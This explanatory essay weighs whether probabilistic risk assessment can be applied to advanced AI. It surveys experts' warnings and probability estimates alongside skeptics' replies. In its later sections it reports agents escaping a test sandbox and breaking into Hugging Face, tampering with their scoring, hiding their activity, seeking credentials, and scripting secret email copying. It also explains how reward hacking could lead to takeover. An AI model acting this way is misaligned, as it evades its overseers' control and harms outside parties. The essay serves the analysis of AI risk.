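# Should Formal Risk Assessment Apply to Emerging Technologies Such as Advanced AI?

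## What is formal risk assessment, and what would it mean to apply it to a new technology?

Formal risk assessment is an explicit, documented procedure for identifying what could go wrong in an activity and estimating how likely and how bad each outcome would be. Nuclear regulators use it for reactors, space agencies use it for spacecraft, and aviation and finance have their own versions. Its best-known form, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), breaks an accident into steps, gives each step a probability and combines these into an overall probability. Engineers developed PRA for machines whose parts they knew well. People now debate whether it can work for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which is still developing and has never caused the catastrophe some people fear. Some prominent scientists and entrepreneurs warn that such a disaster is possible, while equally prominent researchers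 see little cause for alarm.

### Risk as a table of scenarios

A widely used definition comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each set of answers fills one row of a table, with a scenario (s), its probability (p) and a measure of the damage (x). The risk is the complete table, written as R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}.

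They distinguished risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean, for example, is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, but a liner is a safeguard that makes the risk small. More safeguards reduce the risk further but never eliminate it.

Many people shorten all this to "risk is probability times consequence". *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA training course by Siriwardana, teaches engineers that formula, but Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading. Under the formula, a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills one person gets the same score as a plant with a 1 in a million chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000. Both score a thousandth of a death a year, yet few people would call them the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much.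 The far end of the curve shows how likely catastrophes are, which an average can hide almost entirely.

A table of scenarios can include only those that somebody has thought of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment from 1975, said they worried about the accidents nobody had thought of, not the ones on its list. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and added a last row, "other", for everything not on the list. Its probability has to be estimated from evidence, like that of any other row, and one piece of evidence is always available, which is that no unlisted accident has happened in the years of operation so far. This is much stronger evidence for an industry with thousands of reactor-years behind it than for a technology a few years old.

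### The steps of an assessment

The international standard ISO 31000 divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) uses the same division to review methods that AI developers might borrow from other industries. In practice, the work can start before identification, with a plain description of what is supposed to happen. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) calls this the "as-planned" scenario and advises analysts to write it down first.

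Analysts then look for hazards and for the events that could turn one into an accident. The *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives a broken cooling-water pipe as an example of such an initiating event. Analysts then build scenarios, which are the combinations of further failures that would lead from the broken pipe to a damaged reactor core. They calculate the likelihood of each scenario from estimates of how often a pipe of that size breaks and how often each safeguard fails.

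Analysts must estimate severity separately, and their estimates get rougher at each stage. The NRC distinguishes three levels of reactor study: how often the core is damaged, how much radioactive material then escapes, and how that release harms people and property. Uncertainty is smallest for core damage, because analysts understand the protective systems well, and largest for harm to the public, which depends on factors such as wind direction.

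Next the analysts compare the result with a risk threshold, a level set in advance above which the operator must stop the activity or make it safer. If the risk is above the threshold, engineers add a safeguard or change the design, and the analysts run the calculation again. They also revise it when equipment fails in service or when research improves the models. The analysts must keep updating the assessment for as long as the plant runs, because it soon becomes inaccurate otherwise.

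### Event trees and fault trees

Most of the calculation uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree follows an initial failure forward to its possible outcomes, branching at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. A fault tree works back from an accident, or from the failure of a safeguard, to its causes. In the reactor studies that the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes, a fault tree supplies the probability of failure at each branch point of the event tree.

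Suppose a plant has a particular fault once in 100 years, and two barriers can stop it from causing an accident. Barrier A fails 2% of the time. Barrier B, which matters only if A has failed, fails 5% of the time. The event tree has three possible outcomes, and the table gives the yearly rate of each, once for independent barriers and once for barriers that share a weakness.

| What happens after the fault | Independent barriers | B fails half the time when A has failed |
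|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098 | 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098 |
| A fails, B holds | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.00019 | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0001 |
| A fails, B fails: accident | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00001 | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0001 |

With independent barriers, the accident rate is 1 in 100,000 a year. If A and B share a cause of failure, such as the same power supply or careless maintenance crew, B might fail half the time when A has already failed. The accident rate would then rise tenfold, to 1 in 10,000 a year, even though the fault is no more frequent and barrier A is no less reliable. An inspector who tests barrier B alone may not notice any change, because B can still fail 5% of the time overall if it fails in about 4% of the cases where A works.

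Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it is easy to overlook. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) has an example in which a reactor loses outside power, its emergency diesel generators fail and its electric cooling pumps fail. The pumps draw their electricity from the generators, so losing both outside power and the generators is enough to stop the cooling. An analyst who multiplied three separate probabilities would therefore underestimate the risk.

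In a fault tree, analysts multiply the probabilities of failures that must all occur, and add the probabilities where any one failure is enough. Adding is close to exact when the probabilities are small. Siriwardana gives the example of a small system with a tank, a pump, two check valves and two parallel lines of ordinary valves. Each ordinary valve has a 1 in 1,000 probability of failure, and the pump 1 in 100,000. The system's probability of failure is about 1.6 in 100,000. The pump accounts for more than half of that, because a valve failure does harm only if a valve on the other line fails too, so an engineer who wanted a safer system would start with the pump. The calculation again treats the valve failures as independent, and Siriwardana warns that valves of similar design, in the same environment and on the same duty, fail together more often than this assumption allows.

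### Chance, missing knowledge and deep uncertainty

The 2% failure rate for barrier A is uncertain in more than one way. Even if 2% is exactly right, nobody can tell whether A will hold the next time, and further study of the same barrier does not remove this chance variation. The engineers may also lack knowledge of the rate itself. If they have tested A only a few dozen times, its true failure rate could lie anywhere between 1% and 4%. More tests would reduce this uncertainty. In the meantime, the analysts can carry the range through the calculation, which gives an accident rate with independent barriers of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 50,000 a year.

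Kaplan and Garrick marked this distinction by using "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a degree of belief. An event that happens only once, such as a mission to Mars (Kaplan's example), can be given only a degree of belief. They explained what such a number means by comparing it to a lottery. A person who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a basket of a thousand well-mixed tickets. A full assessment puts probabilities on frequencies. Assessors can then say, for example, that they are 90% confident that accidents of a given size are no more frequent than a given rate. On this view, a shortage of data is the reason to use probability, and two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same figures.

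That last claim is harder to defend under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, how they come about or how probable they are. One engineer in the example might insist on a third route to the accident that bypasses both barriers, while a colleague thinks the route physically impossible. More tests of A and B would not settle their disagreement. A follower of Kaplan and Garrick could give each engineer's picture a weight and average the two, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and the engineers would disagree about those instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports much the same problem in research on AI catastrophes, where specialists dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters.

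### Why a new technology is harder to assess

A new technology has little or no accident record, so its assessors have to use data from other technologies. Spaceflight assessors face a similar problem because rockets fly rarely. Siriwardana's course ranks the possible sources of data and gives each an error factor, a number that widens the range around the estimate. The factor is 3 when the same component has a record on another launch vehicle, and 15 when the figure is a non-expert's judgment with no documented process behind it. The scheme suits rockets because a rocket valve resembles other valves. A technology that doesn't closely resemble any other leaves the assessor with only the lowest-ranked sources, or without an agreed reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate how often a new event will happen).

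The design of AI systems also keeps changing. A reactor stays much the same for decades, which gives analysts time to refine their model of it. Jackson and colleagues point out that continual improvement in AI can suddenly shift the probabilities an assessor has just estimated. They add that general-purpose systems can fail in ways that are hard to list, and that the harm depends heavily on how people behave and where they use the system. Classical PRA assumes that analysts can list most of the possible failures beforehand, and Jackson and colleagues judge it a poor fit for AI without substantial adaptation.

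Assessing a new technology also raises a problem of timing, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can control it easily but does not know its effects well enough to say what needs control. By the time the effects are plain, firms and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Risk assessors therefore have the least evidence when their findings could change the most. Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this, and recommended favouring choices that people can later reverse without too much difficulty or expense. Supporters of early assessment can accept this advice and still argue that finding out which choices will be hard to reverse requires at least a rough assessment.

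The NRC says a plant can be kept adequately safe when the estimates are uncertain either by requiring wide safety margins and several layers of defence, or by learning enough to justify narrower margins. With a young technology, that learning has barely begun, so the wide margins are the remaining option, and they add expense and slow development.

### What "advanced AI" covers

In this dispute, "advanced AI" means frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the stronger successors that developers intend to build. Koessler and Schuett write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems that match or surpass people across a broad range of mental work. They note that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all aim to build it. The harms at issue are very large, such as several million deaths or a breakdown of the global political order.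 The most extreme is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Such harm could come from misuse, when someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause it, for instance by creating a pathogen or mounting a cyberattack. It could also happen without anyone intending it, through a loss of control, in which the system pursues goals its developers did not mean it to have and people can no longer correct or stop it. Koessler and Schuett also count structural risks, such as competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety. Such competition could make both misuse and loss of control more likely.

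Misuse and loss of control need different event trees. A misuse scenario starts when someone decides to attack, and the barriers include the AI system's safeguards, the difficulty of obtaining materials and the target's defences. Past crime and terrorism provide at least some basis for estimates. A loss-of-control scenario might start with a flaw in training, and its barriers are tests, monitoring and the power to shut the system down. Analysts have no past catastrophe of this kind against which to calibrate their estimates.

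In either case, something capable may be working against the barriers, unlike when a pipe breaks. An attacker skilled enough to defeat barrier A is more likely than most to defeat barrier B, and a system that deceives one test may well deceive the next. Barriers are therefore likely to share a cause of failure, like the one that raised the accident rate tenfold in the worked example. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk nonetheless treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified. Accounting for the dependencies is laborious because the number of possible links grows quickly, from ten pairs with five parameters to forty-five with ten.

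### Three disputes that often run together

People who argue about whether AI should undergo formal risk assessment may be arguing about whether anyone should assess the risk by an explicit method, whether the result should be a number, or whether that number should bind decisions.

An explicit method requires assessors to write down their scenarios, assumptions and evidence so that others can check them, but it does not require numbers. Several of the techniques that Koessler and Schuett recommend, such as diagrams that trace a risk back to its sources, can be used without any. Jackson and colleagues argue that building a risk model is useful even before anyone fills in the probabilities, because it reveals hidden assumptions and gaps in the evidence. Assessment in this broad sense has wide support, at least among people close to the field. Koessler and Schuett cite a 2023 survey of 51 experts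 from AGI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that AGI companies should assess risks before deploying a system.

People disagree more sharply about whether to express risk in numbers. A Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis contrasts it with qualitative assessment, which generally concludes that a risk is "small", or "bigger" than some other. It is hard to hold anyone to such terms. Jackson and colleagues make this complaint about AI companies' own safety thresholds, where a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon points to a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. Critics of quantification worry that a figure can make people seem to know more than they do. Part of this worry is about single figures, which many practitioners of PRA also reject. The NRC holds that no single number can sum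 up a PRA, and reports a distribution of values for each outcome.

The founders of formal risk assessment were wary of letting a number bind decisions. Kaplan and Garrick denied that any risk is acceptable in isolation, since a sensible person takes a risk only for its benefits, and refuses even then if the same benefits are available more safely. Siriwardana tells NASA's analysts to present the risk of each design but, in general, to recommend none, because the decision-makers may have good reason to choose a riskier one. The NRC calls its own approach "risk-informed" and weighs the results of PRA together with traditional engineering judgment. A rule against releasing any AI system above a set probability of catastrophe would therefore put more weight on the figure than these engineers do, with much less data behind it. However, decision-makers can easily ignore a figure that doesn't bind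 them. Someone who trusts no estimate of the probability of human extinction might still want a hard limit that requires companies to stop at a fixed point, defined by what a system can do in tests.

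## What have prominent scientists and entrepreneurs warned about advanced AI?

Public warnings about advanced AI have become more specific since 2014. The early ones said only that a catastrophe was possible. By 2026, several well-known researchers were estimating its probability, and some said it could come within a few years. A plausible scenario is enough to show that a catastrophe could happen, but estimating its probability requires a way to weigh that scenario against the alternatives, and predicting when it would happen requires evidence about how fast the technology is changing.

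### Warnings that a catastrophe is possible

In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, called AI probably the biggest existential threat to humanity and suggested national or international oversight. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He reasoned that such a system could redesign itself ever faster, and that people evolve too slowly to keep up. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in January 2015 that machines would at first do many jobs without being very intelligent, but that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. None of the three was an AI researcher or gave a probability.

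Specialists joined them that same January in an open letter drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's future. More than 150 people signed at first, including Hawking, Musk, the founders of the AI company DeepMind and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They asked for research, and an accompanying twelve-page document set out four problems: building a system correctly, building the right system, protecting it from attack, and keeping control of it if it turns out to be wrong. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, circulated the letter to find common ground between colleagues who saw superintelligent AI as a serious threat to human existence and others who thought press coverage of their field was one-sided. A signature is therefore poor evidence of how likely the signer thought a catastrophe was.

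In March 2023 the institute published a much more demanding letter. Its signatories, including Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The laboratories did not pause. The signatories also wanted developers to build powerful systems only when they had well-justified confidence that the risks were manageable, with more confidence required for systems with larger possible effects. This comes close to asking for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but the letter did not describe how to make or judge one.

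Two months later, hundreds of experts signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was short so that people who disagreed about most other questions could sign it. People who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 and people who put it at 1 in 2 could both agree with it.

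In October 2025, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that the petition defines superintelligence as technology that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build such systems safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Developers would have to wait for evidence of safety, whereas the 2015 letter let them continue while researchers looked for the dangers. The petition did not specify what evidence would be enough.

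### The Hugging Face incident

Until recently, these warnings rested mainly on argument because AI systems had done little that resembled the feared scenarios. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (February 2026), Bengio said that some of his concerns had been only theoretical a year earlier. Researchers had since found early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models, and signs that the models could tell when they were being tested. Bengio did not estimate how likely the feared scenarios were.

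A much larger case followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could mount cyberattacks. OpenAI had tried to isolate the test from the internet, but the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published reports in August. According to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared channel, and roughly 700 joined the attack and divided the work among themselves. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

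The incident is good evidence that present agents can get past barriers their developers relied on, cooperate in large numbers and attack targets nobody assigned them. It also illustrates how barriers can share a cause of failure. An assessor who treated the 1,200 agents as independent tests of a barrier would badly underestimate the chance of a mass breakout, because an agent that finds a gap can tell the others. Milder cases have come to light since. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected behaviour, including systems that concealed mistakes or sought credentials without permission. Google has acknowledged that its Gemini agents entered three real companies' systems during a security test.

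There is much less evidence about extinction. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) argue that the incident unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim for full control. An event tree for extinction would need probabilities for both of those steps, and for later ones, such as whether the agents could keep power while people tried to shut them down. The incident provides data only for the early branches, and even that data may be a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary work, because these agents were taking a test of their attacking skills.

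### Warnings that give a probability

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, though he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In the fuller version of his reply in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Hubinger called the extinction risk from present chatbots low. He was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems build their own successors, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for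 aligning it.

The BBC put this figure to Hinton the next day. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes him as saying that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. He also said it would be very foolish to put the risk as low as 1%. These statements are compatible, because someone can have no method for calculating a probability and still think the situation too unfamiliar for a very low one. But this reasoning gives no grounds for preferring 10% to 5% or 30%.

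Hinton told NDTV that his usual range of 10–20% for the risk from advanced AI was more a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that the number had no basis in science, Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. He wanted people to understand that the risk was serious, and compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. The number works well enough as a warning, but AI has no equivalent of the crash records and road tests that can show how often a car rolls over.

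Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, later ran safety work at the US government's AI centre, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called these personal judgments. Together, the estimates imply that he expects the annual risk to rise. A steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so a total of 15% would require nearly 6% in each of the last two.

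In November Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto in a series named after Hinton. He said he had no quantitative model or reference class, and that any number he gave was a subjective opinion. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he does not expect development to go quite that fast, but he thinks it remains exceptionally high even with realistic government action.

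He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so his remark implies a probability of at least roughly one in five. That is a lifetime figure, easily consistent with 15% over three years, and because it is much more precise than "high risk", critics can dispute it.

The numbers in circulation describe different events, over different periods and on different conditions:

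| Who | Event | Period and condition | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | Within 30 years | 10–20% | La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within 10 years | 10% "not unreasonable" | NDTV |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within 10 years | More than 10% | IBTimes Australia |
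| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Within 1 year; within 3 years | 4%; 15% | Infobae |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | If companies build as fast as they can | About 50% | Christiano and Wiblin |
| Tegmark, September 2026 | Loss of control | In the next few decades, if the race is unrestrained | "Way above 50%" | CBS News |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Civilisational catastrophe | None given | 10–25% | IBTimes Australia |
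| Eliezer Yudkowsky, safety researcher | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | Near certainty | IBTimes Australia |

Averaging these figures would make no sense, because people could lose control of AI without dying out, and Yudkowsky's near certainty depends on somebody building superhuman AI with present methods. Most of these claims would go in separate rows of the kind of risk table that Kaplan and Garrick proposed. Kaplan and Garrick would have accepted a degree of belief as a probability, but none of these figures came with a breakdown into steps, so someone who disagrees with one cannot identify the step in dispute.

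### Warnings that it is near

In 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), Hinton recalls that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thinks it could come in 10 or fewer. He expects a smaller disaster sooner. In a November interview, he compared the Hugging Face incident to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and said that a "Chernobyl" would follow this year or next. He meant something like an AI attack that causes serious power cuts or halts the financial system for a week, from which society could recover. Unlike most of the warnings, people can check this prediction by the end of 2027.

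Amodei also changed his mind in 2026. In September, he took up the phrase used in *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of AI companies had published in July. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI progress has sped up sharply since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The other is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei accepts that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but fears that within six to twelve months a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would fall far short of extinction, but he expects the possible damage to keep growing if safeguards do not improve. Critics say such warnings also serve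 the commercial interests of the companies that issue them.

Christiano warns of a much worse outcome over a similar period. He sees a high risk of takeover within three years and a meaningful one within six to twelve months, partly because AI is improving so quickly. He cites a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, on which AI systems did acceptable work less than 2% of the time a year ago and about 40% now. He also thinks that AI advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his concern that machine learning research, though messier than mathematics and in need of more computing power, resembles it enough to see similar gains, and that the companies are investing far more in automating this research. By November he put the chance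 of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, though he had little confidence in the data.

Faster progress would make an AI takeover easier, and Christiano argues that training could lead a system to attempt one. Developers score a system's behaviour and reinforce whatever scores well, which sometimes includes cheating. If they penalise the cheating they catch, the system may learn to cheat in ways they don't catch. A sufficiently capable system might then treat the people who check its work as an obstacle to a high score, and taking control from them would be the surest way to remove that obstacle. The Hugging Face agents, which targeted the scoring of their own test, fit the early steps of this argument. The last steps remain conjecture, and the danger in the next year or so depends heavily on them.

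Outsiders also struggle to check the claims about speed. Christiano said that three METR researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic looking at private data and reached a similar conclusion to his, but could not publish their results. He complained that the companies hold most of the important information. An independent assessor would face the same difficulty.

### What the warnings ask for

The people who issued warnings in 2026 mostly want development to slow down, but disagree about how much. Yudkowsky wants to stop all training of superhuman systems. Coxon has suggested agreements to pace development and a temporary ban on raising capabilities. Bengio wants limits on deploying models that can evade human control.

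Amodei opposes a halt, and argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. A supporter of the 2023 letter might answer that society could have used the time to improve security, write laws and develop methods of assessment, none of which had to wait for dangerous models. In September, Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside the companies and that companies, and then governments, coordinate. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him on the need for pacing, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

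*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, gives formal assessment a more prominent place than the first essay did. It proposes legislation built on five principles, starting with risk assessment requirements, followed by testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a fair objection to quoting a single percentage without conditions, including the 10–25% attributed to him, but not to PRA, in which engineers routinely calculate how much a new safeguard would lower the risk.

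Hinton wants governments to regulate AI more like medicines. 24 часа's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* reports that he wants a body like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would require companies to provide convincing statistical evidence that a new model does more good than harm before they release it. He compares the present approach to the sale of thalidomide in the 1950s, before anyone knew that it caused severe birth defects. He also supports a proposal from Finland's president, backed by 32 other countries, for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and common standards for the most advanced models, according to Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026). The comparison with medicines suits harms that occur often enough to count, such as fraud or bad medical advice. It suits extinction less well, because researchers can observe injured patients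 in a drug trial and withdraw the drug, but nobody could run a trial in which extinction was a possible result. Regulators would have to test for warning signs, such as deception or the ability to escape from a test, and then judge how much these added to the risk.

Paul Christiano said that present risk assessment was probably not mature enough to notice when things were starting to go wrong (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He would slow AI development now, until security, governance and risk management are good enough for companies to stop in time if they have to. If he is right, companies required by law to assess their systems now could issue reassuring reports about systems that are dangerous.

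## Why are other researchers unconcerned?

Most of the well-known researchers who dismiss talk of human extinction still worry about other harms from AI. Andrew Ng, who helped start the research team Google Brain, considers cyberattacks a real risk. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, fears catastrophic failures if AI is used in nuclear operations. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Hinton and Bengio, comes closest to being unconcerned about AI in general. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and has "zero concerns" about the incidents of summer 2026. He still thinks AI needs safety standards.

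Some of their reasons are claims about probability, which an assessment could test. Others are about motives and priorities, which people could still dispute even if they agreed on the probability.

### Present methods may never produce a dangerous system

LeCun told reporters in Seoul on 12 October that AI taking over the world was science fiction. According to the Korean outlet iNews24, he said that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, only reproduce existing human knowledge. He thinks a robot that can handle unfamiliar situations will need a completely new kind of AI, one that predicts what to do next as a person does. He also expects progress to come gradually in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear.

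His two exceptions matter a great deal because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. Christiano fears rapid progress for this reason. If AI systems can improve AI methods, their weaknesses in other areas may not last. LeCun could answer that a machine has to learn about the physical world from experience, and that more code can't speed this up much.

LeCun is also trying to remove the limits he describes. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that his new company, AMI Labs, works on "world models", AI for the physical world, which he expects to end the dominance of language models. If he succeeds, the new systems will lack the weakness that reassures him about the present ones. His argument is therefore a reason to lower the estimated probability that language models will cause a catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to lower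 the estimate for AI as a whole. An assessor would need to estimate the two separately.

### Intelligence need not bring a drive to dominate

Another of LeCun's arguments applies to any kind of AI. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself create a wish to dominate. People and other animals compete for power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and nobody has to build that drive into a machine.

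The takeover Christiano describes doesn't require such a drive, because control would help the system get a high score. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* makes LeCun's point about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It says they were neither ambitious nor loyal to one another, and were only pursuing the goal OpenAI had set. Even if this account is correct, the agents still broke into another company's systems.

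*AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) gives the older example of the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988. Within a day it infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, although it had no wishes. But the worm could not change its methods when people tried to remove it, and a takeover would require a system that could. A risk assessment would need experiments to measure how often training produces systems that resist correction.

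### The Hugging Face incident as bad engineering

LeCun blames the Hugging Face break-in on the people who built the test. He told Forlini that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, but that the sandboxes (the isolated environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The journalist Eoin Higgins largely agrees, arguing in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server. Higgins also argues that commentators panicked because they accepted the industry's account of its own power.

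Much of the agents' behaviour doesn't seem to be what OpenAI asked for. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI had expected the agents to work alone rather than together. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. Some agents tried to interfere with the scoring, and others looked for ways to alter or conceal parts of their activity. Better sandboxes might have kept all this inside OpenAI, but the agents could still have tampered with their scores.

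In a later case that involved no escape, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

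Even if LeCun is entirely right about the sandboxes, accidents that companies could prevent but don't are still part of the risk. Suppose that a well-built sandbox fails 1 test in 1,000, a careless one fails 1 in 10, and companies build a fifth of them carelessly. The overall failure rate is then about 1 in 50. Almost all of those failures come from careless sandboxes, so an assessor who looked only at the best available design would miss them. LeCun's low opinion of the laboratories' security is therefore a reason to assess the companies as well as their models.

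### Science fiction and practical engineering

In 2015 Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, mainly meaning that the problem was too distant to work on. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a reply that people are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI, so its development is more like a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe.

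Ng now relies less on the argument that the risk is distant. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told Bloomberg TV in September that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". It also reports that in December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction over a century was roughly one in 10 million. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is at least a million times higher, even though it covers only a decade.

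Most of their disagreement about priorities follows from these numbers. In a world of 8.3 billion people, Ng's estimate implies an average of about 830 deaths over the century, or eight a year. If he is right, ordinary cybercrime deserves far more attention. Hubinger's estimate implies an average of more than 830 million deaths within ten years. Kaplan and Garrick warned that averages can hide catastrophes, but these averages show how much depends on the probability. Constantin reports no calculation behind Ng's figure, so Ng and Hubinger have both left outsiders to choose between opinions without supporting calculations.

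Ng wants the industry to concentrate on "practical engineering problems" and on better testing and safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable. This is a reasonable goal, but it is hard to separate from formal risk assessment, because engineers can't decide whether a safeguard is good enough without specifying which failures it should stop and how often it may fail. This work would also produce much of the evidence needed to check Ng's own estimate.

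Khlaaf asks for rigour more directly, saying in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, because otherwise they resemble religious arguments. The Romanian outlet Mediafax, summarising a November WIRED article, reports her view that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation.

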